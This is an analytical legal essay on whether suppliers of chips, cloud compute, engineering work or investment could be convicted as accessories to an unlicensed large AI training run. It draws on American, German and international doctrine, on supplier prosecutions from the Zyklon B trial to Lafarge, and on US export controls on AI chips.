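American courts dealt with indifferent sellers before there were any international tribunals. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), prosecutors charged merchants in upstate New York with conspiracy for selling sugar, yeast and cans to people who ran illegal stills. Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York reversed their convictions. He wrote that a seller does not become a conspirator by carrying on a lawful trade while knowing that a buyer will misuse the goods. The seller must promote the venture himself and have some stake in its outcome.

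The Supreme Court agreed with the result, but for the narrower reason that the evidence didn't show the merchants knew their customers were conspiring with anyone. The Court left open whether a seller who did know could be convicted.

In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a mail-order drug company in Buffalo that sold morphine to a country doctor in South Carolina. The government had told the company that an average doctor needed about 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. This doctor was buying 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, and the company offered discounts on bulk orders and pushed its customers to buy more. The Court reasoned that a jury could infer much more from a large order of morphine than from a large order of sugar, because the law already restricted morphine and its capacity for harm was obvious.

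AI chips fall somewhere between sugar and morphine. As with sugar, anyone in the United States may buy them, and a developer that orders 20,000 may have lawful plans. If a statute required a licence to own a large cluster, chips would look more like morphine, and a seller that filled a huge order without seeing the licence would risk conviction. Charging its usual prices also helps the distributor in the running example. A special discount for splitting the order among three shell companies would look like the "stimulation" that helped convict the drug company.

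Aiding and abetting, unlike conspiracy, doesn't require an agreement, and lower courts have never fully agreed on when a seller is guilty of it. The usual American test, which also comes from Hand, requires that the accomplice want to bring the crime about. In *Backun v. United States* (1940), another federal appeals court took a different view in the case of a man who sold stolen silverware knowing that the buyer would carry it across state lines. Judge John Parker thought it absurd that someone who sold a gun to a known murderer could escape liability by showing that he had charged full price. Parker's example is hard to answer, but more courts have followed Hand's test.

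*Rosemond v. United States* (2014) arose from a marijuana deal in which somebody fired a gun. The Supreme Court held that an accomplice to the offence of using a gun in a drug crime must know about the gun in advance, while he can still walk away. If he carries on with that knowledge, he intends the whole crime, including the use of the gun. The amount of help matters very little, and assistance with one part of the offence is enough. In a footnote, the Court expressed no view on whether a shopkeeper is an accomplice if he sells a gun to a criminal "knowing but not caring" how the buyer will use it.

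That footnote describes the indifferent distributor almost exactly, and the question is still open. *Rosemond* is clearer about the engineer, who works on the run itself. If he knows that the run is unlicensed and restarts it anyway, a jury can find that he intended the crime, even if he would rather be working on something else.

The requirement of advance knowledge also affects sellers of goods and sellers of services differently. A distributor that learns about the run a week after delivery has already given all its help. A cloud provider keeps helping until the run ends, and the offence is not complete until the total passes 10^26 operations. If an account manager learns halfway through that the customer has no licence, the provider can still cut the customer off, and if it continues the service, it is helping knowingly from then on.

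### What carries over from the civil rulings

The Supreme Court's recent statements about ordinary businesses that serve wrongdoers come from civil suits for damages. All of them are useful to a criminal defence lawyer, some much more than others.

The case closest to criminal law is *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached drug cartels. A federal statute generally protects gun makers from such suits, but not if they took part in unlawful sales, so the justices had to decide whether the companies had aided and abetted crimes by gun dealers. Justice Kagan's opinion, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), held that they had not. A manufacturer does not become an accomplice just by failing to make independent retailers follow the law.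 The companies knew that some dealers broke the law, but Mexico did not identify particular illegal sales the companies had helped with. The opinion contrasted them with the drug company in *Direct Sales*, which Casemine, a legal-research site, describes as the Court's model of culpable help.

Because the Court was applying the criminal rule, its reasoning applies directly here. A chip maker that sells through distributors and knows only that some chips end up in unlawful clusters would be safe from liability. A distributor that knows the customer, the date and the size of the training run is much more exposed, because a prosecutor could identify the specific crime it helped with.

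The U.S. Supreme Court case *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) concerned a statute that lets victims of terrorism sue anyone who aids an attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the Islamic State use their sites. The justices unanimously rejected the claim. They considered six factors, including the amount of help and the defendant's state of mind and relationship with the wrongdoer. The weaker the evidence of either help or knowledge, they reasoned, the stronger the evidence of the other must be. The companies had dealt with the terrorists at arm's length, as they did with billions of other users, and had mostly failed to remove them, and nobody claimed that the attacker had used the sites to plan the attack.

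The cloud provider has a weaker claim to the same position because it rents a large block of capacity to one customer under a negotiated contract, and that capacity performs part of the offence. The ruling helps it more on omissions. The Court found no duty to cut off customers who misuse a communications service, and added that even if such a duty existed, breaching it would not by itself turn inaction into aiding. A legislature that orders cloud providers to disconnect unlicensed developers should therefore attach a penalty to that order, because a provider that ignores it would not necessarily become an accessory.

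It is uncertain how far *Taamneh* binds a criminal court. In a passage quoted by the law firm Rieders Travis, the Court described the civil and criminal rules as roughly similar but not identical, and declined to work out the differences.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) goes furthest in protecting service providers. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, 163,148 notices of illegal music-sharing in roughly two years. By their account, Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for it, while disconnecting hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court reversed. It held that a provider is liable for a customer's copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way, which a plaintiff can show only by proving that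 the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. A provider is not liable merely because it kept serving customers it knew were infringing.

That rule is about copyright. If it applied in criminal cases, neither the distributor nor the cloud provider could be guilty, since standard chips and rented servers have many lawful uses. The Copyright Act does not mention helpers, and the majority was reluctant to extend liability that earlier judges had created. But Congress wrote a general criminal rule for helpers, 18 U.S.C. § 2, and nothing in *Cox* narrows it.

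Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule far too generous to providers. She pointed out that it would let a provider connect a customer without liability even if he said a rival had just cut him off for piracy. She would have asked whether Cox intended to help, and she relied on an old principle of civil law that a person who acts knowing that a result is substantially certain counts as intending it. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, can be liable for aiding the shooting even if he would prefer that nobody got hurt. Cox lacked that certainty because it knew which connection had been used for piracy but not who had used it.

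Her approach would make the knowing distributor liable and answer the question that *Rosemond* left open. Only two justices joined it, in a civil case, so a prosecutor could cite it as an argument but not as authority. It should still worry the cloud provider, which knows its customer's name and meters every hour of use, and so has most of the information that Cox lacked.

*Cisco v. Doe*, the surveillance case, adds the least because the U.S. Supreme Court ruled out the suits altogether and never decided how much help or knowledge would have been enough. The allegations, which no court has tested, still show what a tailored service might look like. The plaintiffs allege that Cisco's engineers designed a system to identify members of a persecuted religious movement, and that Cisco promised in its marketing to serve the campaign against them. A cloud provider that designed its network around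 one unlicensed training run, and advertised that it did not ask about licences, would have difficulty arguing that it was an ordinary business.

### Ordinary business under German law

German law normally requires only conditional intent (*dolus eventualis*) from an aider, meaning that he sees a crime as possible and accepts it. This standard would be very harsh if applied to commerce, because a shopkeeper who sells crowbars and knows that some customers may be burglars could be liable for aiding burglary.

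German courts use a special test for "neutral acts", meaning ordinary professional conduct that happens to help an offender. The Federal Court of Justice holds that such help loses its everyday character and is punishable if the offender is aiming exclusively at a crime and the helper knows it. It normally does not hold a helper guilty if he only thinks a crime is possible, unless the risk he recognised was so high that he had effectively made it his business to support someone plainly inclined to commit one.

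In 2000 the court applied this test to bank staff who had helped customers hide money from the tax office by moving it abroad anonymously. Transferring money is ordinary banking, but disguising the sender made sense only if the customers had something to conceal. A cloud provider would be doing something comparable if it agreed to split a customer's bill across several accounts so that none of them showed a large run.

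The word "exclusively" could cause difficulty in an AI case because most developers also do lawful work. It is probably better read as referring only to what the offender will do with the help, since the bank's customers presumably had honest incomes too. On that reading, a distributor that knew the chips were for the unlicensed run would be an aider, even if the developer later used them for something harmless.

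*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines a related problem in which the AI developer is the supplier. Two Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars worked with computer scientists to construct scenarios in which a user generates child sexual abuse images with somebody else's model. They varied details such as whether the model was a download or an online service, whether its intended uses included nudity, and how well it filtered requests. They conclude that the user is the main offender, and that a person responsible for the model may be guilty of assisting if he had at least conditional intent. His technical expertise, the quality of his filters and any features for sharing images can affect the outcome.

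Those details matter for much the same reason as the disguising of the bank transfers. A person who publishes a general image model with good filters knows only that strangers might abuse it, which is the kind of risk the neutral-acts test allows. Leaving out the filters and advertising the model for nude images makes the risk much higher and more obvious. The study interprets statutes and does not report convictions, so a court could draw the line elsewhere.

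Section 27 of the Criminal Code covers any person who intentionally assists and has no exception for staff, so the engineer in the running example could not rely on his employment contract. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also state that when a company provides the model, its legal representative may be liable but its employed developers may not, which is too reassuring.

### Deliberately not finding out

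All of these tests give a supplier some reason to avoid learning too much. American courts address this with the doctrine of wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The case was civil, but the Court took the idea from criminal law, and criminal courts now use the Court's wording.

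Both the help and the knowledge are hard to prove. In *United States v. Giovannetti* (1990), a man had rented a house to gamblers, who used it for illegal bookmaking. Judge Richard Posner reversed his conviction for aiding them because the trial judge should not have instructed the jury on wilful blindness. The landlord had shown little curiosity, but he had done nothing to avoid learning the truth.

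A distributor that asks twice about the size of a cluster, gets two evasive answers and then ships the chips has been incurious, and perhaps reckless. If its sales director then tells staff to stop asking and to delete the question from the order form, the company has taken a deliberate step to avoid learning the answer. The distinction may depend on a single email. It also favors companies that never had the question on their forms, which is the best argument for making customer checks compulsory.

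Wilful blindness can substitute only for proof of knowledge. Where a court also requires purpose, the prosecutor still has to prove that the supplier wanted to help. German law has no separate doctrine of wilful blindness, but someone who suspects the truth and looks away usually has conditional intent, which is enough for most crimes. Under the neutral-acts test, though, he is guilty only if the risk that he was helping a crime was very high. The Rome Statute defines knowledge as awareness and doesn't mention deliberate avoidance. American export rules define knowledge more broadly than the criminal courts do, which matters to chip exporters.

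### When no single employee knows enough

A large company can be ignorant of a crime without anyone arranging it. Suppose the cloud provider's billing system shows one customer using 0.5 × 10^26 operations. An account manager has heard the customer mention a second site of similar size. A lawyer in the compliance department has read that this developer's licence application failed. Together these facts reveal the crime, but the employees who have them have not shared them with each other.

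Coco discusses the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of finding one responsible person when programmers, companies and officials each contribute to an AI system. It is similarly difficult to find one person at a cloud provider who had the required knowledge.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an American appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals as the law required. The court reasoned that companies divide up information and should not escape liability by doing so.

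Later courts have been wary of pooled knowledge. In a 2010 civil fraud case, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a similar instruction because it could make a company liable for knowing misconduct when no individual had known of anything wrong. The objection is even stronger for aiding and abetting, because although three innocent pieces of information may add up to knowledge of a run, they cannot add up to a desire to help with it. *Bank of New England* also involved a duty to report, and the offence was the bank's own failure to do so. Pooled knowledge fits that kind of rule much better than it fits accessory law.

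English courts also do not combine what different employees know to find a company guilty. Their rule was that the company's "directing mind" must be guilty. In 2023 Parliament loosened this rule by making companies liable for economic crimes that a senior manager commits within his authority. The Crime and Policing Bill included a clause to extend this to all offences. An account manager would seldom count as a senior manager.

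In Germany, an owner or manager who carelessly fails to supervise a business can be fined if proper supervision would have prevented an offence or made it much harder to commit. The company can be fined as well. A prosecutor could argue that a cloud provider should have made its separate billing, sales and compliance departments share information. The penalty would be for poor organisation, not for helping with the training run.

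### The four helpers under each test

In the table, each helper dealt with the developer on ordinary terms and knew about the unlicensed run early enough to refuse, except in the last column, where the helper knew only that the customer trained large models. The international rows treat unlicensed training as if it were a crime that those courts could try.

| Test | Distributor | Cloud provider | Engineer | Investor | Any of them, knowing only that the customer trained large models |
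|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial effect and knowledge (*Furundžija*, *Taylor*, *Šainović*) | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty if the money made a real difference to the run | Not guilty |
| Specific direction (*Perišić*, since rejected) | Probably not guilty | Probably not guilty, unless it reserved capacity for this run | Guilty | Guilty only if he gave the money for this run | Not guilty |
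| Purpose of facilitating (Rome Statute, Article 25(3)(c)) | Probably not guilty | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty only if he meant the money to help the run | Not guilty |
| Knowing contribution to a group's crime (Rome Statute, Article 25(3)(d)) | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Probably guilty | Not guilty |
| US federal aiding and abetting | Unsettled | Unsettled | Guilty | Guilty if he wanted the run to happen; otherwise unsettled | Not guilty |
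| German aiding, with the neutral-acts test | Probably guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty | Probably guilty if he knew the money was for this run | Not guilty, unless the signs of a crime were very strong |

The results in the last column are nearly all the same because training large models is lawful, so a supplier can know about it without knowing of any crime. The choice of test matters only if a prosecutor can prove that the defendant knew about the particular run. Even then it hardly matters for the engineer, who is involved closely enough in the run to be liable under every test.

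The tests give different results for the distributor and the cloud provider. The customary rule, the group rule and probably German law punish them for knowingly helping. The purpose rule in the Rome Statute probably doesn't, and the question has remained unsettled in American law for more than 80 years. The courts that convicted the suppliers in the Zyklon B and van Anraat cases relied on knowledge, but those suppliers had sold the means of killing people. A judge may find it harder to send somebody to prison for indifference to a missing licence. A legislature can avoid the uncertainty with a facilitation offence that requires only knowledge, such as section 2339A.

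For the investor, what he knew when he paid matters more than which test the court applies. If the developer pitched a 1.2 × 10^26 run and admitted that it would be unlicensed, the investor is in much the same position as the distributor. If the plan took shape after he had paid, he is not an accessory under any of the tests, although a second payment would change that.

The engineer's best defence would be that he believed a manager who told him the licence had arrived. That is a mistake of fact, and it would normally clear him. He can't claim he didn't know the run's size, because he divided the work between the two sites. If he knew there was no licence but didn't realise the law required one, he made a mistake of law, which is rarely a defence. In Germany it would excuse him only if he could not have avoided the mistake, and an engineer working on one of the largest training runs in the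 country could have asked a lawyer.

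## Suppliers prosecuted for helping weapons programmes and atrocities

Whatever the legal test for an accessory's knowledge, prosecutors need evidence to meet it, and businesses rarely write down that they are helping with a crime. Prosecutors have still won convictions against the owner of a pest-control firm whose gas went to Auschwitz, a trader who sold chemicals to Iraq, engineers who made parts for Libya's nuclear programme, and a cement company that paid armed groups in Syria.

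### The Zyklon B trial

Zyklon B was a pesticide made almost entirely of prussic acid. The German army and the SS used it against lice, and at Auschwitz and other camps the SS also used it to murder people. The Hamburg firm Tesch & Stabenow was its exclusive agent east of the Elbe, although the manufacturer shipped the gas directly to customers.

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Bruno Tesch, who owned a firm that sold Zyklon B, along with his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and the firm's senior gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn. The charge was supplying gas used to kill Allied nationals, "well knowing that the said gas was to be so used", according to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Zyklon B Case* (1947), the official law report. Tesch's lawyer argued that selling a product with legitimate uses was a war crime only if the seller supplied it specifically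 for killing. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, did not take up this argument. He told the court to decide whether Zyklon B had killed Allied nationals, whether Tesch's firm had supplied it, and whether the accused knew what the SS would do with it.

The evidence against Tesch came from his own staff. Emil Sehm, a former bookkeeper, testified that in autumn 1942 he had found one of Tesch's travel reports in the firm's files. In it, Tesch described a meeting where senior army officers complained that burying the growing number of Jews they shot was unhygienic, and proposed killing them with prussic acid. He wrote that he had suggested using the gas in a closed room, as with vermin, and had offered to train SS men. Sehm said he had copied the main points but burned his note the next day on a friend's advice. One stenographer remembered reading that Zyklon B could be used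 on people. Another said Tesch had told her in about June 1942 that this was already happening, and had seemed as shocked as she was. Tesch denied all of it. The prosecution apparently had no copy of the travel report, so the case against him depended on these witnesses' memories.

The prosecutor had no direct evidence against Weinbacher and relied on his position in the firm. Weinbacher ran it for up to 200 days a year while Tesch travelled, could read the travel reports and the accounts, and earned a commission on profits. Auschwitz was the firm's second-largest customer in 1942 and 1943, and by early 1944 it was receiving nearly two tons of gas a month. His lawyer replied that the deliveries were not proof, because killing even a million people took so little gas compared with delousing that nobody would have noticed the difference in the figures. In his summing-up, the judge advocate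 said the prosecution was relying less on direct evidence than on "the general atmosphere and conditions of the firm itself".

The court convicted both men, and the British hanged them. Their lawyers had asked for mercy, arguing that the SS would have punished the men or found the gas elsewhere if they had refused. A chip distributor might similarly argue that a competitor would have filled the order, but this probably would not help much.

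Drosihn was acquitted even though he had seen more of the camps than Weinbacher admitted to seeing. He had inspected delousing chambers at Sachsenhausen and Ravensbrück, and said he had once told Tesch that he saw things in the camps that were contrary to human dignity. But he had no part in selling the gas. The judge advocate advised that Drosihn could not be guilty, whatever he knew, if he could neither influence nor prevent the deliveries to Auschwitz. The court gave no reasons, so it may have acquitted him on that ground or because it doubted that he knew about the killings.

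At a cloud provider, the person most like Drosihn is a technician who replaces failed servers and has heard rumours about a customer. The account manager who can refuse the contract is more like Weinbacher. The engineer in the running example cannot rely on Drosihn's acquittal, because he divides up the run and restarts it himself.

The trial is a poor guide to how much proof a court would require today. It lasted eight days, and a modern jury might well refuse to convict a deputy based on the atmosphere in his office. Quantities would also matter differently in an AI case. The amount of gas delivered could not prove what the SS did with it, but under a compute threshold, the amount of computation used on a model is part of the offence.

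### Van Anraat's sales to Iraq

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, supplied Iraq with at least 1,160 tons of thiodiglycol in the 1980s, according to Disarmament Insight (2009), a blog on arms control. Thiodiglycol has lawful uses in ink and textile dyeing, but it can also be converted in one chemical step into mustard gas, which Iraq used against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians.

Italian police arrested van Anraat in 1989 at the request of the United States. He fled to Iraq and lived there until the American invasion of 2003, when he returned to the Netherlands. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that, in a 2003 magazine interview, he admitted supplying the chemicals but denied knowing that they were going to Iraq or that anyone would make poison gas from them. Dutch prosecutors charged him with complicity in war crimes and in genocide.

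Van Anraat's denials were hard to believe, because more than a thousand tons of thiodiglycol is far more than one country would be likely to need for ink. In March 1988, Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed about 5,000 people. JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009) reports that he carried on as Iraq's only supplier of thiodiglycol after the attack, which the Dutch Supreme Court also treated as evidence that his help was intentional. A shipment sent after Halabja can't have contributed to the killing there, but a trader whom Iraq had deceived about the purpose of his chemicals would presumably have stopped selling them once the attack became world news.

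In December 2005 the district court in The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years in prison. According to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*, the court acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew, when he supplied the chemical, that Iraq would use it to destroy the Kurdish population. Genocide is killing, or certain other acts, committed with the intention of destroying a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and a seller can know that a government gasses people without knowing that it has that intention.

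The appeal court agreed on both charges in 2007 but raised the sentence to 17 years, saying van Anraat was "driven by naked greed". Opinio Juris' *Dutch Court Concludes Anfal Campaign Wasn't Genocide* (2007) read the appeal ruling as a finding that Iraq's campaign against the Kurds had not been genocide. On that reading, van Anraat's knowledge would not have mattered. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in June 2009 but cut the sentence by six months because the proceedings had lasted too long.

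Under a ban on superintelligence, a supplier would be in much the same position as van Anraat on the genocide charge, because it could know about a huge training run without knowing what the developer meant to build. If the law instead set a compute threshold, it would be enough for the supplier to know the size of the run and that the developer had no licence.

Van Anraat also applied to the European Court of Human Rights, which rejected his application. According to the International Crimes Database's *Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat v. The Netherlands*, the court found that using chemical weapons in war was already a crime under customary international law when he made his sales. Prosecutors in an AI case would have no comparable customary law to rely on.

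### The Khan network and the destroyed files

A. Q. Khan's network sold Libya much of the equipment for a uranium-enrichment plant. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer who specialised in vacuum technology, worked for the network from 1998, and his sons Marco and Urs joined him in 1999. The indictment listed 13 kinds of help, according to the Bundesstrafgericht's *Urteil vom 25. September 2012* (2012), the judgment of Switzerland's Federal Criminal Court. The family equipped workshops in Dubai, Turkey and Malaysia, redrew centrifuge blueprints, trained mechanics and made 1,382 valves, some of which it delivered.

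Centrifuges are dual-use items because the same plant can produce a lot of low-enriched uranium for power stations or a little highly enriched uranium for bombs, depending on how its operators connect the pipes. The judges therefore had to consider whether the Tinners had promoted work on weapons and whether they knew it. The indictment alleged that Friedrich Tinner had at least accepted that he was supporting a weapons programme from May 1998, when Pakistan tested nuclear bombs, and that his sons had done so from 1999 at the latest. It did not claim that they were certain.

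The physical evidence was unusually good. In October 2003 the authorities stopped the *BBC China*, a German cargo ship carrying falsely declared parts for 2,208 centrifuges from Dubai to Libya. They seized most of the parts at an Italian port but missed some, which went on to Libya. That December, Libya announced that it would give up its weapons programmes and told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had been working on enrichment for more than ten years.

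The Swiss government then destroyed much of the other evidence. Police had seized a large quantity of documents and computer data from the family, and the United States wanted Switzerland to hand over the sensitive material or destroy it. The justice minister's department warned that without the files prosecutors would probably have to drop the case. In November 2007 the government ordered the files destroyed anyway, under IAEA supervision, because others could have used the information to build weapons. A parliamentary oversight committee later called the decision disproportionate. The case survived partly because a prosecutor happened to find a copy of the police's final report and 39 folders of supporting documents in an archive in December 2008.

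In August 2007, the government had also refused to let prosecutors pursue suspected spying and unlawful acts for a foreign state in the case. The New York Times reported the following year that the CIA had paid the Tinners as much as $10 million for their help against Khan's network. The charges against the family cover conduct only up to 18 June 2003, and American researchers have since described a contract, dated that same month, between Marco Tinner and a CIA front company.

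The Tinners agreed to a shortened procedure, similar to a plea bargain, and the court convicted them in September 2012 of promoting the production of nuclear weapons. AFP (2012) reported that Urs received 50 months in prison, Marco 41 months and Friedrich a suspended sentence of 24 months. The maximum sentence was ten years. Urs had already spent about 50 months in German and Swiss custody and Marco about 41, so nobody went back to prison.

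Swiss prosecutors were less successful against an electronics contractor who had designed a control system for 64 centrifuges. They alleged that Marco Tinner had paid him 30,000 Swiss francs in advance and invested another 100,000 in his company. The contractor argued that the destroyed files included chat messages with Marco Tinner that could have cleared him. According to the Bundesstrafgericht's *Urteil vom 12. November 2014* (2014), the judge refused to drop the case over the destroyed files but said that missing evidence had to count in the accused's favour. Swissinfo reported that the court acquitted him.

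South Africa's main prosecution also ended without a prison term. Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer living there, arranged for a workshop south of Johannesburg to build the piping that would feed uranium gas into Libya's centrifuges and remove it. Police found the equipment in 2004, packed in 11 shipping containers, and the workshop's owner agreed to testify. Wisser pleaded guilty in 2007. The court suspended his entire 18-year sentence, placed him under supervision for three years and confiscated money he had earned. Khan never stood trial because Pakistan's president pardoned him.

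An AI prosecution could run into the same conflict between secrecy and proof. The best evidence of a prohibited run might be the model or the code that produced it, and a government that thought the model dangerous would have good reason to keep both out of court. Intelligence services would also want informants inside the companies that supply unlicensed developers, and it would be awkward to prosecute those informants.

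### Lafarge in Syria

Lafarge, a French cement company, had built a plant at Jalabiya in northern Syria for about $680 million. As the civil war worsened in 2012, Lafarge evacuated its foreign staff but kept the plant running with Syrian employees until Islamic State captured the site in September 2014. Lafarge's Syrian subsidiary paid armed groups for safe passage through their checkpoints and bought raw materials from suppliers that Islamic State controlled.

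The company's executives eventually agreed to share revenue with Islamic State, paying it 750 Syrian pounds for each ton of cement sold. In return, they wanted the group to block or tax cheaper Turkish cement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Lafarge Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Provide Material Support to Foreign Terrorist* puts the payments to Islamic State and the al-Nusrah Front at about $5.92 million between August 2013 and October 2014.

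Much of the evidence came from the executives' own emails. In July 2014 a senior executive wrote that the company was ready to share the "cake" if there was one, and explained that he meant profit. Many of the people involved used personal email accounts, and they had intermediaries submit invoices with false descriptions. They also backdated an agreement to make it look as if one intermediary had stopped negotiating with Islamic State soon after a UN resolution against doing business with the group. These steps strongly suggest that the people who took them knew something was wrong.

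Lafarge and its Syrian subsidiary pleaded guilty in New York in October 2022 to conspiring to provide material support to foreign terrorist organisations. The judge ordered them to pay $777.78 million, about 11 times the revenue the subsidiary had earned during the scheme. It was the Justice Department's first such case against a company.

On 13 April 2026 the criminal court in Paris convicted Lafarge and eight people of financing terrorism. It found that they had provided €5,593,897 to three armed groups, according to the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Communiqué de presse* (2026). The court accepted that none of the defendants shared the groups' ideology. It was enough for a conviction that they knew who was receiving the money and that it would help pay for terrorism.

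The defendants said that the armed groups had extorted the money. The judges found no sign of extortion in the emails and held that Lafarge could have closed the plant at any time. According to *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026), the presiding judge said that Lafarge had shown it was not acting under compulsion when it sought help against its Turkish competitors. The court also rejected the claim that French intelligence had wanted the company to stay in Syria, and added that such a request would not have been a defence.

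The court sentenced Bruno Lafont, Lafarge's former chief executive, to six years in prison and his deputy Christian Herrault to five. The longest sentence, seven years, went to a Syrian intermediary who is still at large. The court fined Lafarge the maximum of €1.125 million for financing terrorism, about a fifth of what the armed groups had received. It added a customs fine of €4.57 million for breaking sanctions, which Lafarge must pay jointly with four former executives.

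These convictions are not final, because all nine defendants appealed on 28 April. A month later the appeal court released Lafont and Herrault under supervision (Doğansoy, 2026, *Lafarge : les deux ex-dirigeants condamnés pour financement du terrorisme remis en liberté*). Lafont denies knowing about the payments, and the new trial is not expected before 2027 (Bamba, 2026, *Syrie : verdict attendu le 19 mai sur la remise en liberté*). A separate French investigation into whether Lafarge was complicit in crimes against humanity continues.

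The main legal dispute is about intent. The law firm Gide argues in *Jugement Lafarge* (2026) that the court reduced the mental element to almost nothing by treating payment to a known terrorist group as sufficient, whether or not the payer wanted any attack. Gide advises large companies and has an interest in a narrower rule, but its description seems fair. The offence of financing terrorism exists so that prosecutors don't have to link a payment to a particular attack.

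A legislature could do the same for AI by listing developers that nobody may supply, which would make a supplier's knowledge much easier to prove. The French court did not need a list, because the legal definition of terrorism does not depend on one. It found separately that internal documents and news coverage had left the defendants in no doubt about what these groups were. Few AI developers will be as notorious as these groups, so a supplier would probably need a list to have fair warning.

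The court also convicted two successive security managers, whose work included advising on which groups controlled the area and checking that the payments arrived. Like Drosihn at Tesch & Stabenow, they were employees with a specialised job, but checking the payments was part of the crime, while Drosihn's technical work had no connection with the deliveries to Auschwitz.

### Comparing these cases with an AI supplier

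Investigators could follow Zyklon B, thiodiglycol and centrifuge parts from seller to buyer, and could trace Lafarge's money through invoices and emails. AI supplies would also be traceable, because chips come with serial numbers and shipping papers, and cloud providers bill for every hour of use. But knowing who received the chips does not show which model the chips were used to train.

Suppliers may be punished more lightly when their help doesn't lead to deaths. Tesch's and van Anraat's customers killed large numbers of people, and the Paris court said that Lafarge's money had strengthened Islamic State's ability to carry out attacks in Europe. Libya never built a bomb, and the Khan network's suppliers received the lightest punishments. Plea deals, time already served and missing files explain part of that leniency, so the absence of victims can't explain all of it. Still, an unlicensed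 training run can be a complete crime without hurting anybody, and judges would probably see its suppliers as closer to the Tinners than to Tesch.

All the convicted suppliers had some reason to know what they were helping with, either from inside information or from public events. An AI supplier would have emails and perhaps a questionnaire that the customer had filled in badly. It would be much less likely to learn how its product was being used from a public event like the Halabja attack, because nobody outside the developer can see a training run. The closest equivalent might be a regulator's announcement that it had refused the developer a licence. A supplier that kept selling to the developer after that would have trouble claiming ignorance.

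These suppliers also dealt with their customers for a year or more, which gave them time to learn the truth and chances to stop. A cloud provider with a long contract is in a similar position. None of these convictions involved a supplier like the distributor in the running example, which made one sale at its usual price and hid nothing.

### The suppliers whom nobody convicted

Successful prosecutions are a biased sample of suppliers, because they leave out any supplier whose customer stayed in power and kept its secrets. Each of these cases came to court after something unusual exposed the customer or the supplier. After British forces occupied Hamburg, Tesch's former employees there were free to talk. Iraq lost a war in 1991 and had to declare its chemical suppliers to UN inspectors. Libya gave up its programme and opened its records. In the Lafarge case, a Syrian news site and *Le Monde*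 reported the payments in 2016, and two campaign groups and 11 former employees then filed a complaint.

Some suppliers were not prosecuted even after investigators had found them. Malaysian police decided in 2004 that the company making centrifuge parts there had not known what the parts were for, and Malaysia did not prosecute it.

Gerhard Peters ran Degesch, the company that controlled the production of Zyklon B. He admitted that an SS officer had told him in 1943 that the gas would be used to kill people, and he arranged deliveries without the usual warning odour. A German court convicted him in 1949, but another acquitted him in 1955. By then the law no longer punished help that had achieved nothing, and prosecutors could not prove that gas from those deliveries had killed anyone. Under ordinary accessory law, a chip distributor that admitted knowing about a plan for a prohibited training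 run could also be acquitted if prosecutors could not prove that its chips had contributed to the run.

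## Exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment

Prosecutors would struggle to convict a distributor as an accessory for selling chips at its usual price to a developer planning an illegal training run. If the developer is in China, American prosecutors have an easier charge. Exporting an advanced chip there without a licence is an offence, and so is financing, storing or transporting the chip while knowing about the breach, regardless of how the buyer uses the chip. American export law therefore already punishes much of the help a foreign AI developer needs, although it has no offence of helping to train a model.

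### Which sales need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use items through the Export Administration Regulations. Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on how powerful it is, where it is going and who will receive or use it.

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened those limits after Nvidia had designed chips that fell just below them. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) covered more chipmaking equipment, including some machines made abroad with American technology. A firm in Malaysia can therefore need an American licence to ship a machine that has never been in the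 United States.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for applications to sell certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. One condition is that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States.

The bureau tightened the rules again in November 2026. The new rule took effect on 19 November, with public comments open until January 2027, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States.

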